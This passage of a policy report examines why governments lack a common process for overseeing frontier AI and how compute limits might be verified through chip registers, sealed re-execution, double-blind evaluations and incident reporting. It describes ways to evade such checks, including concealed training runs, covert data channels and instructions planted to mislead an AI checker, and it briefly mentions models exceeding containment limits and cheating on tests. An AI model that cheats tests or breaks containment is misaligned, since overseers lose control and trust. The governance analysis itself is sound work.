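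The talks also depend on trade. China's commerce ministry said the September round took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai had expected trade teams to steer the talks towards trade issues such as export controls, but saw an advantage in their frequent meetings and fairly stable relationship. However, a dispute about chips can delay work on safety. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, China threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had nevertheless set the next round for 27 November.

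### Whether anyone else can compel them

The European Union is arguably best placed to impose a common process, because it can shut a company out of a market of 27 countries. Supporters hoped for a "Brussels Effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European rules because following one strict standard is easier than following several. Chatham House finds that this has not yet happened in AI. Europe has few frontier developers and makes few chips, and many countries that might have copied its rules have looked elsewhere for a model.

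The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only since August, so it is early to judge. But time won't remove one limit on using market access as leverage. The Financial Action Task Force has power because other countries depend on its members. With AI, Europeans want American models and so partly depend on the companies they are trying to regulate. A company that dislikes a condition can threaten not to offer its model in Europe.

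Middle powers could try acting together. More than 20 countries backed the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call in September, but the United States and China did not. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI companies were right to say that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards for developing AI safely.

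President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit the models they use, but he also said France intends to compete in building frontier models, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). If France succeeds, it will have its own secrets to protect from such audits.

These countries' main difficulty is that they need access to the models they want to control. Chatham House thinks anxiety about access has made them less willing to support strict rules. The anxiety is reasonable, since even Britain's AISI temporarily lost its early access to new American models. A country that leads a campaign for inspections risks its own access, while every other country shares the benefit. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could seriously damage American AI companies by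 withholding chips and equipment. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO, so such a coalition seems very unlikely.

### Objections from the Global South

Many poorer countries complain instead that a few rich countries and companies will write the rules without them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. At the conference where Xi announced WAICO's creation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

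India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory because five countries kept their nuclear weapons while all other members promised not to build any. Kenya or Indonesia could see an agreement to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading in much the same way, especially if it restricted chips or open models. The nuclear treaty at least promised its members help with peaceful nuclear technology.

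Governments also have different priorities. Chatham House finds that many in the Global South care most about getting infrastructure, training data and computing power. A model that works much worse in Swahili than in English is already a problem for a Kenyan official, who may see an AI agent taking over a well-defended network as someone else's problem. Governments with these priorities can still take severe risks seriously. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned the Security Council against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become "tomorrow's catastrophe".

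These objections affect what a future process would have to offer, since many countries would have little reason to join without a real role or some access to the technology. They don't explain why the United States and China refuse inspection, because neither country needs Brazil's approval to accept it.

### Companies and antitrust law

Another explanation is that the companies have commercial reasons to resist transparency, limits on capabilities and outside checks, and have far more money than the officials who would oversee them. Chatham House notes that the £100 million Britain committed to its institute over two years is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. It also reports that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, successfully pushed to weaken the AI Act's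 rules for foundation models.

This is good evidence that companies and friendly governments can weaken a law, but weaker evidence that companies are the obstacle to international inspections, because some of them are asking for something similar. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the Security Council to agree on common testing standards and work out how to verify what models can do. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for international safeguards.

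Companies may risk little by making such requests while the United States has a veto, but they also have a reason to mean them, because they face much the same incentives as states. A company that delays a dangerous model alone loses customers to its rivals, while a rule that delays everyone does it much less harm. A company can therefore want a global rule and still fight a national one that its foreign competitors could ignore.

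Companies can't easily solve this problem by agreeing among themselves. American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can recover three times their losses. If the leading laboratories agreed to hold back every model above some capability threshold, customers could argue that the laboratories had conspired to restrict supply.

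Safety may be a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not allow competitors to restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful.

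Companies can therefore reasonably fear antitrust cases over a joint pause, but they have much less reason to fear them over sharing test methods or warnings, which needn't limit what anyone sells. In 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Antitrust law also doesn't stop governments from acting. Congress could require the same delay that companies can't safely agree on, and American courts let competitors lobby together for such a law. Antitrust law helps explain why companies have no common process, but it does little to explain the lack of one between governments.

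### Too many forums

States can also choose where to discuss AI. Political scientists call this forum-shopping, and it can weaken every forum, because a government that dislikes one body's demands can turn to another. In the second half of 2026, governments discussed AI at the UN's Global Dialogue, the Security Council, the G20, WAICO's founding conference and the US–China talks.

The two leading powers have both worked through more than one forum. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the United States signed the G20's Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, as did China, and shortly afterwards attacked global control of AI at the UN. China calls the UN the main channel but has also founded an organisation in Shanghai and deals with the United States directly.

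Still, forum-shopping explains less than it seems to. It does the most damage when states leave a forum with strict requirements for one with weaker ones, and no global forum on AI has ever required access to models. A single forum doesn't guarantee a strong result either. Governments negotiated inspections for biological weapons in one forum, and the United States still rejected the draft. American negotiators got an exemption for private companies by taking part in the Council of Europe talks rather than by going elsewhere. Even with fewer forums, the United States and China would still object to inspections.

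### Disagreement about the danger, and slow diplomacy

Some governments may not believe in the danger. At the UN, Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. A government that sees no danger has no reason to accept inspection, which would expose its secrets and bring nothing in return.

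Disagreement about the danger does not seem to be the main obstacle to a common process. The Trump administration withdrew two models in June because it feared their cyber capabilities, and in November Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". The American and Chinese leaders now both say in public that AI needs some limits. Although their views of the danger have moved closer over the year, neither has offered the other access to a laboratory.

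Diplomacy is slow, too. The United States and China took four months after agreeing to talk to announce an incident channel, and WAICO took about a year from proposal to signature. Chatham House thinks the diplomats who would have to negotiate on AI remain largely unaware of its implications. But governments can act quickly when they want to, as the Fable 5 directive showed, and much of the delay between the United States and China was political. Drawing on his experience as an American diplomat, Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or stalled over unrelated issues.

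Delay is harmful whatever its cause, because AI capabilities advance in the meantime. When American and Chinese officials met for talks on AI in May 2024, OpenAI had just released GPT-4o. By the time their presidents agreed to restart the talks, Anthropic's Mythos was finding serious flaws in widely used software.

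## Whether an agreement could be verified without exposing secrets

Two rival governments will open their laboratories only if each expects to detect any cheating by the other. This requires verification, which means checking that another party is keeping to an agreement without relying on its word. In frontier AI, the checks that reveal the most also provide the best opportunities for spying.

A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train it. An inspector who reads the training code may learn methods that a rival lacks, and one who walks through a data centre may learn what military work it does. Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a test for biological weapons skills may itself contain dangerous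 knowledge, and that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass.

Governments worry less about exposing secrets to their own inspectors than to those of a rival government. Chinese regulators can already examine training data and algorithms, and Dario Amodei has proposed putting an independent evaluator with an employee's access inside laboratories, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

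How much inspectors need to see depends on what the agreement limits. It could limit how much computing power a country has and where, what a training run does, what a finished model can do, or how people use the model. Counting chips exposes little about a model, but checking how people use it could mean reading their conversations.

### Counting the chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so production is fairly easy to monitor. Besides ASML and TSMC, the supply chain depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, entering it in a register and following it from owner to owner with random audits. Inspectors could compare the register with factories' production records. They would learn how many chips each owner has, which is sensitive, but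 nothing about their models.

A state could get around a register by buying through front companies or by hiding chips it already had. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

No international register of chips exists, and American export controls are the closest existing test of one. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. It has since requested Nvidia's records and checked sites with Singapore's police, but the case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed also provides computing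 power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, so even a perfect record of where its chips are would not show who uses them. The American rule of 16 November therefore requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users.

A chip could also report its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another device answer instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that this method probably needs better chip security first.

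### How small a secret training run can be

Suppose an agreement limits the size of training runs and a state wants to break it secretly. At an effective 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip running for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) performs:

(4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 chips, while a run of 10^24 needs about 290. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about a kilowatt of power per chip, and they describe how sites of different sizes look from outside:

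| Chips at one site | Power | Training in 100 days | Visible from outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The 29,000-chip run would be hard to hide because the site would draw 29 MW day and night and release it all as heat. Inspectors can use satellites to look for the cooling equipment without the state's permission, and electricity records would help if the state shared them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to check against a list of declared sites. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all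 four smaller ones.

The 290 chips would fit in three containers and use roughly as much power as a large supermarket. Millions of businesses use a similar amount of electricity, so the site would not stand out in satellite images or power records.

A patient state could also hide the larger run. If the run took a year instead of 100 days, 10^26 FLOP would need only about 7,900 chips, and a site that small is below the size that satellites reliably detect. The state could also split the work between six sites of about 5,000 chips each, though training across distant sites is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The roughly one million chips without a known owner would be enough for about 35 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. But the 10 MW figure rests on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies can probably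 do better.

Any fixed threshold becomes less useful as training requires less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After four years, the 29,000-chip run would need only about 360 chips. Negotiators could leave the limit at 10^26 FLOP, which would allow the dangerous capability, or lower it and ban runs that inspectors can't find. Faster chips also make runs harder to find because the same computation fits in a smaller building.

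This is already a practical issue for the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A secret run of that size probably wouldn't produce a frontier model from scratch today, since DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute. But it would be ample to further train a model that someone else had published. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. If a register covers every chip from the factory onwards, the size of the building needed to house them matters much less.

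### Inspectors and devices in the data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are being used for. Governments could immediately start with the simplest method: sending inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have done similar work for decades, but no international body has done it for AI. Inspectors would see the site's layout and perhaps its security weaknesses, but they couldn't tell an allowed training run from a banned one by looking at the racks.

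If inspectors couldn't settle the question, they could insist on switching the chips off. This exposes no secrets and is easy to check, but it stops the useful work, so governments would want a less drastic option.

Hardware might make it possible to verify an agreement without exposing secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. One of these is a tamper-resistant meter on the chip that counts its operations. It would reveal the amount of computation but not the content. Nobody had a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's software might falsify the readings.

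Software can also infer from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests with cooperative users. No one has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

A cruder approach is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links with each other and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to users but not the data that groups of chips must exchange in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code. A state could try to evade the limit by adding hidden cables or developing training methods that need less communication.

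### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could learn much more if they could check the actual calculations without taking the data away. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how this might work between two hostile governments. The system relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, but in practice nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data or find different data that give the same hash.

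1. A device on the data centre's outside connections calculates hashes of everything that passes through and sends only the hashes to the foreign inspectors.
2. The operator keeps the data and a record of what the chips were doing.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching data into a sealed set of computers at its own site. If the data no longer give the same hash, the operator has failed the check.
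5. The sealed computers repeat the calculation, compare the result with the record and check whether the agreement allowed the work.
6. Only a short verdict leaves the sealed computers.

A small random sample of records can be enough to detect cheating. If an operator has falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of catching at least one false record, however many records there are. But 0.1% of the work of a million chips equals the work of 1,000 chips, which could perform 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Having the same chance of catching a violation as small as 290 chips in that million would take about 10,000 checks.

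Sampling catches false records but not missing ones, so the easiest way to cheat might be to run a secret job and smuggle out the result. An operator could hide information in the timing or format of ordinary network messages, or send it by radio or through the power lines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would prevent information from being hidden in network traffic, though radio and power lines need separate defences. Simple glass splitters copy the device's output so the operator can check that it sends inspectors only the hashes. The device existed only as a design, but the researchers estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

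The repeated calculation also has to match the original exactly. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The operator therefore has to record the hardware, the software and how it grouped users' requests. A mismatch might still come from a fault rather than fraud. Cankaya leaves open how the two sides would decide which it was, and frequent false accusations could destroy the agreement.

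Another weakness is that the design works best for data centres that answer users' requests, while most compute limits apply to training. Training moves far more data between chips, so inspectors would have to monitor either much faster connections or a much larger sealed area.

Companies had begun building parts of such systems by 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines network monitoring and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has equipped racks of H100 servers as a test site, where a government-funded team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. These projects are useful, but one rack is much smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, and neither company has had to deal with a hostile government that owns the building.

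### Testing a model that nobody can see

Methods for checking what a finished model can do without exposing the model are more developed. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an evaluation organisation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer designed to keep even the machine's owner from seeing the data inside. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions.

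OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2026 trial in which evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. OpenMined, the non-profit that made PySyft, had run an earlier trial with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, but with an old public model and public data. The 2026 trial was progress because both sides had something to protect and one of them was a foreign government's institute. CAISI, the American institute, has also agreed to work with OpenMined on confidential testing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

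The trial didn't show that the method would work between the United States and China. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model that few spies would risk much to steal. The enclave was also in Google's cloud, which Singapore could accept more easily than China could. Harack thinks today's enclaves are good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on them to withstand a determined effort by a great power.

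Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. To protect secrets, they propose a neutral data centre that both sides guard and inspect. Cankaya's version of the data centre uses three sets of computers from separate supply chains, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the room until the results from all three match.

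Nuclear researchers have built instruments that check warheads without revealing their design, which is a similar task on a much smaller scale. The instruments analyse the radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passes. But according to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A facility that runs a frontier model is vastly more complicated.

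A state could also submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights in use, provided they can monitor the computers that run the model. Testing in a sealed facility would not fix a bad test, and it would make some problems harder to notice. The less information leaves the facility, the harder it is to tell that a model cheated or that the test had a setup error, as AISI's hardest test did.

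### Checking use, and relying on insiders

Rules on how people use a model are probably the hardest to verify, because the same model can do both permitted and forbidden work. The evidence is in private conversations and, for governments, in classified ones. One proposal is to have an AI model read sampled records inside the sealed computers and return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A party breaking the rules could plant instructions in the records to mislead that model. Researchers have built early versions of this system but haven't shown that they would work against a hostile state.

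Military use is even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons to face severe political obstacles. A drone can carry its own chips, so inspectors couldn't check it by monitoring data centres.

People who work on a secret project can reveal things that no device would find, such as a small training run in an ordinary building. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff are likely to be effective for many kinds of agreement. There is a good precedent in Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed much of the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which inspectors had no right to visit.

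An insider who reports a violation can also reveal model weights or military plans, so an agreement would need a protected channel that accepts evidence of cheating without collecting those secrets. A state can weaken the channel by dividing up the work so that few employees understand it, or by threatening employees' families. A project with 290 chips may also need only a handful of people, leaving few who could report it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious AI risks, but no international scheme offers AI researchers safety abroad if they report their own government.

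### How long a limit would last

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a limit that covers only closed models works only until open-weight models catch up. When British and American testers examined the open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it still trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

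Many leading Chinese developers publish their models, so a dangerous capability could become freely available soon after they develop it. Six months could be enough to fix many software flaws, but negotiating a treaty takes much longer.

The gap might change if the leaders stopped. Followers would be catching up to a fixed level of capability, but they would also lose the new closed models whose output they can train on. Scher and colleagues thought a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. A limit meant to last therefore has to cover developers of open-weight models too, and inspectors have to test those models before publication.

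### Verification or political will?

Some researchers think the lack of reliable verification is preventing an agreement. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that international AI agreements are unlikely to succeed without reliable verification. The US vice-president, JD Vance, gave a similar reason in 2025 when an interviewer asked about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he didn't know whether the United States would, because China might not pause as well. American objections in 2001 to biological weapons inspections also support this view.

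Others think governments could verify an agreement now if they wanted one badly enough. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they see no political will to adopt it. The forum essay *If you can't trust then verify* argues that the world could stop racing at any time.

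The events of 2026 fit the second view better. Governments haven't taken even the steps that need little new technology and expose few secrets, such as a shared chip register. Sending a warning requires no inspectors, yet the US–China channel for AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, he objected to the control itself, not to the quality of the checks.

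But better technology would reduce the political will needed. Today a government would have to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres and trust them not to steal anything. With a sealed facility that worked, it would have to reveal only a few agreed results.

Verification could also quickly become the main obstacle. If a serious accident persuaded Washington and Beijing to accept limits next month, they could count chips and station guards, but most of the methods that protect secrets would still need years of development. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support this work, according to Amodo. The work costs little compared with building data centres, and it doesn't require the two governments to agree on anything first. Delay makes verification harder, because a secret training run needs fewer chips each year.

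## Proposals that work through national evaluators and regulators

Several proposals avoid part of the verification problem by having national bodies inspect laboratories. American officials would deal with American companies and Chinese officials with Chinese ones, while other governments would receive an assurance, a test result or a prompt warning. The American and Chinese governments should find these proposals easier to accept because no foreign inspector would enter a laboratory. But the proposals can work only as well as the national bodies do, and most of those bodies have no power over the developers.

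### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues described one such scheme in detail in 2023. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, borrowing from the way existing bodies audit aviation authorities and national controls on money laundering. It would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree on a minimum standard for overseeing civilian AI, including how to evaluate models.
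2. Each country writes the standard into its own law and has a regulator apply it to companies.
3. The organisation audits the country's oversight and certifies the country if it meets the standard.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. After a transition period, a country needs such bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

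The organisation would monitor companies directly only in countries that asked it to, probably because they couldn't afford to do it themselves. Countries with frontier developers could design their own regulators to protect the developers' secrets.

A working version would meet most of the six conditions. It would have a lasting mandate, staff, a method for auditing regulators, a duty to report the results and an agreed response. It would have a right of access to models only through the national regulator. If an American laboratory found that its model could break into well-defended networks, it would have to tell the American regulator. Other governments would learn only at the next audit, perhaps years later, whether the regulator handled such cases properly. The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could escape the standard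 by taking over a project.

### Would large markets enforce it?

Countries are usually tempted to let others enforce international rules. Trager and colleagues argue that the fifth step reverses this incentive, because a country that doesn't enforce the bans loses its own certificate and the others stop buying from it.

The argument depends on what each country expects the others to do. Suppose a country would lose C a year if certified countries stopped buying its AI-related goods, and U a year if it gave up AI from an uncertified United States. If r is the probability that the others really would cut it off, it is worth enforcing the ban when:

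r × C > U

Suppose, for illustration, that C is $80 billion and U is $50 billion. A country that is certain the others would act (r = 1) enforces the ban. If it thinks the chance is only 50% (r = 0.5), it expects to lose $40 billion by refusing, which is less than U, so it keeps buying American AI. In a small group of early members, C might be only $20 billion, and the country would refuse even if it were certain the others would act. The scheme could therefore be stable once it covered most of the world's trade, but it would be weakest at the start. That is a problem because Trager and colleagues think a small group may have to go first.

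Large markets have enforced this kind of rule before. Under a law from 1989, the United States bars shrimp from countries that it hasn't certified as protecting sea turtles. Judges at the World Trade Organization objected in 1998 to how American officials applied the law, but accepted their revised approach in 2001. So a ban based on certifying countries can survive a legal challenge. But most countries would find it very hard to give up American AI, far harder than Americans would find it to give up some shrimp. A customs officer also can't tell whether the programmers of a car's software used a coding agent from an uncertified country.

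Recent politics makes enforcement look even less likely. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that in September 2026 every G20 member endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding American text that advises against new regulatory bodies for AI. The endorsers included Britain and Canada, which both say they want stronger oversight.

The assumption is much more plausible if the United States helps run the scheme. Members would then have little to lose by enforcing the bans, and could lose access to a huge market if they didn't. But such a scheme could most easily punish the countries that build no frontier models.

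### Accepting each other's tests

Under mutual recognition, a country's authorities accept a foreign test result in place of their own. An AI company would give one institute access to a model, the institute would test it using a shared method, and regulators in other countries would rely on the report. Companies would face one test instead of several, and a country such as Kenya would get a result it couldn't have produced itself.

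Governments already accept each other's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, so a product certified by one member usually doesn't need a certificate from the others. Since 2014, however, members have generally had to accept each other's certificates only at the lower levels of assurance, and tests for dangerous AI capabilities would belong at the higher levels.

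Australia may be the first country to try something similar for frontier AI. A parliamentary committee has recommended that the country's planned AI law give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the committee suggested that laboratories training models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. For example, Australia might accept a British or American evaluation of an OpenAI model. The recommendations don't change the law, and the summary doesn't mention any foreign institute promising to do this work.

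When institutes recognize each other's results, they also adopt each other's mistakes. If each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability and their mistakes are independent, the chance that two both miss it is 4%. If the second accepts the first one's result instead of running its own test, the chance stays at 20%. Even AISI, the best-funded institute, made a setup error on its hardest network. But most institutes can't get access to unreleased models, so without another institute's result they would often have none.

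Even AISI depends on the laboratories' goodwill for access, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British law. If Britain closed that gap, every country that recognised AISI's results would benefit.

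### A charter for the Network

The Network would be the obvious place to agree on recognition. When the Network took its present name, the UK government described its work as exchanging knowledge and helping countries align on best practices, a description that includes no obligations for members.

A formal charter could change this without giving the Network any inspectors. To make recognition work, it would need to settle at least:

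- which results members must share, and how quickly
- when a member must accept another's result, and how it can challenge one
- who pays for a permanent secretariat
- how new members join, including whether China could.

One charter would also be simpler than separate deals between pairs of members, since the ten members can form 45 pairs. It could give the Network a lasting mandate, permanent staff, an agreed method and a duty to report. Access and any response to a dangerous result would still depend on national law.

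Funding and politics are both obstacles. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A charter that required it to share results on American models would need approval from an administration that rejects international control of AI. Willing members could sign first, but without the United States the charter would lack the institute best placed, legally and politically, to examine OpenAI and Anthropic.

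Britain and Canada, one of the 45 pairs, have made a start. In October 2026 they renewed a partnership from 2024, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer published the terms. The two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, which falls short of recognising test results. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The terms contain no deadlines, and a country outside the Five Eyes, such as Kenya or Japan, would have no access to the most useful channel.

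### What incident reporting would have changed in Australia

A duty to report incidents requires less of governments than recognition does, because they don't have to agree on how to test a model. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposed mandatory reporting of serious incidents within about 72 hours. The group's examples include the theft of model weights, harmful cyberattacks by AI, failures of biological safeguards, and systems that go beyond their intended limits, according to The Free Press Journal. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, says the aim is not to create a global regulator.

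The Medicare breach would probably have counted under the last of these examples. How much the rule would have helped depends on when the 72 hours start. If they had started when OpenAI's security team wrote up the incident, on 12 August at the latest, the company would have had to report it by 15 August. It emailed Australia 26 days after that, on 10 September, so the rule would have cut the total delay from 84 days to 58. Australia's deputy prime minister would also have known about the breach before he met Sam Altman on 1 September.

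That assumes the report went to Australia. If the rule had required OpenAI to tell only the American government, Australia would have had to wait for American officials to pass the news on. Under the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, each country names a contact point that is available at all times. A similar contact point for AI would have been better than an inbox for public tip-offs, and could have shortened the nine days it took for the news to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

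In October 2026 a group of scientists wrote a letter asking for a registry of incidents and standards for containing models during tests. Unlike a reporting deadline, a standard that kept models without safeguards off the open internet would have prevented the Medicare breach. A standard that required developers to review their logs promptly could have shortened the 55 days in which nobody noticed it. Testing is a good focus for standards, since Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face break-in and a similar case at Anthropic all occurred during testing. But a model may need the internet for some realistic tests, so the standard would have to specify when developers may allow it.

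The registry would have made much less difference for Australia. It would be more useful afterwards, when other companies could check their own records for the same pattern. Someone would have to run it, and neither the letter nor the 72-hour rule would on its own give anyone the right to look for incidents that companies had missed or hidden.

Governments would also have to decide what is too minor to report. If every case of a model exceeding its limits counted, including routine cheating in tests, officials might receive so many reports that they overlooked the serious ones.

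Companies may report more readily if they don't expect to be punished for it. The Australian committee recommends barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, while still allowing them to investigate independently. Similarly, since the 1970s, pilots in the United States who promptly report an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA have usually been able to avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Pilots report voluntarily, however, and companies that are legally required to report should need less encouragement.

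None of this covers a dangerous test result when no incident has occurred. In a November 2026 paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any incident occurs. He proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator when a model has serious cyber capabilities and people could foreseeably be exposed to them. His proposal comes closer to covering the laboratory's result tonight, but a model that stays inside the company might not qualify, and the notice would go to a national regulator and might not reach other countries.

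### The wording of the Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. The Canadian prime minister's office initially listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

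OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration, which remains open to new signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when it came out, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The first of the declaration's three parts commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. This would improve on the G7's loosely formatted company reports. But the most dangerous findings are usually sensitive, and the declaration doesn't set out who decides which findings are sensitive.

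In the second part, the developers' firmest promise is to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Few other international texts cover unreleased models. But the promise doesn't specify any result that would oblige a company to use these mechanisms. The weakest promise is to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its own evaluators can therefore carry on as before.

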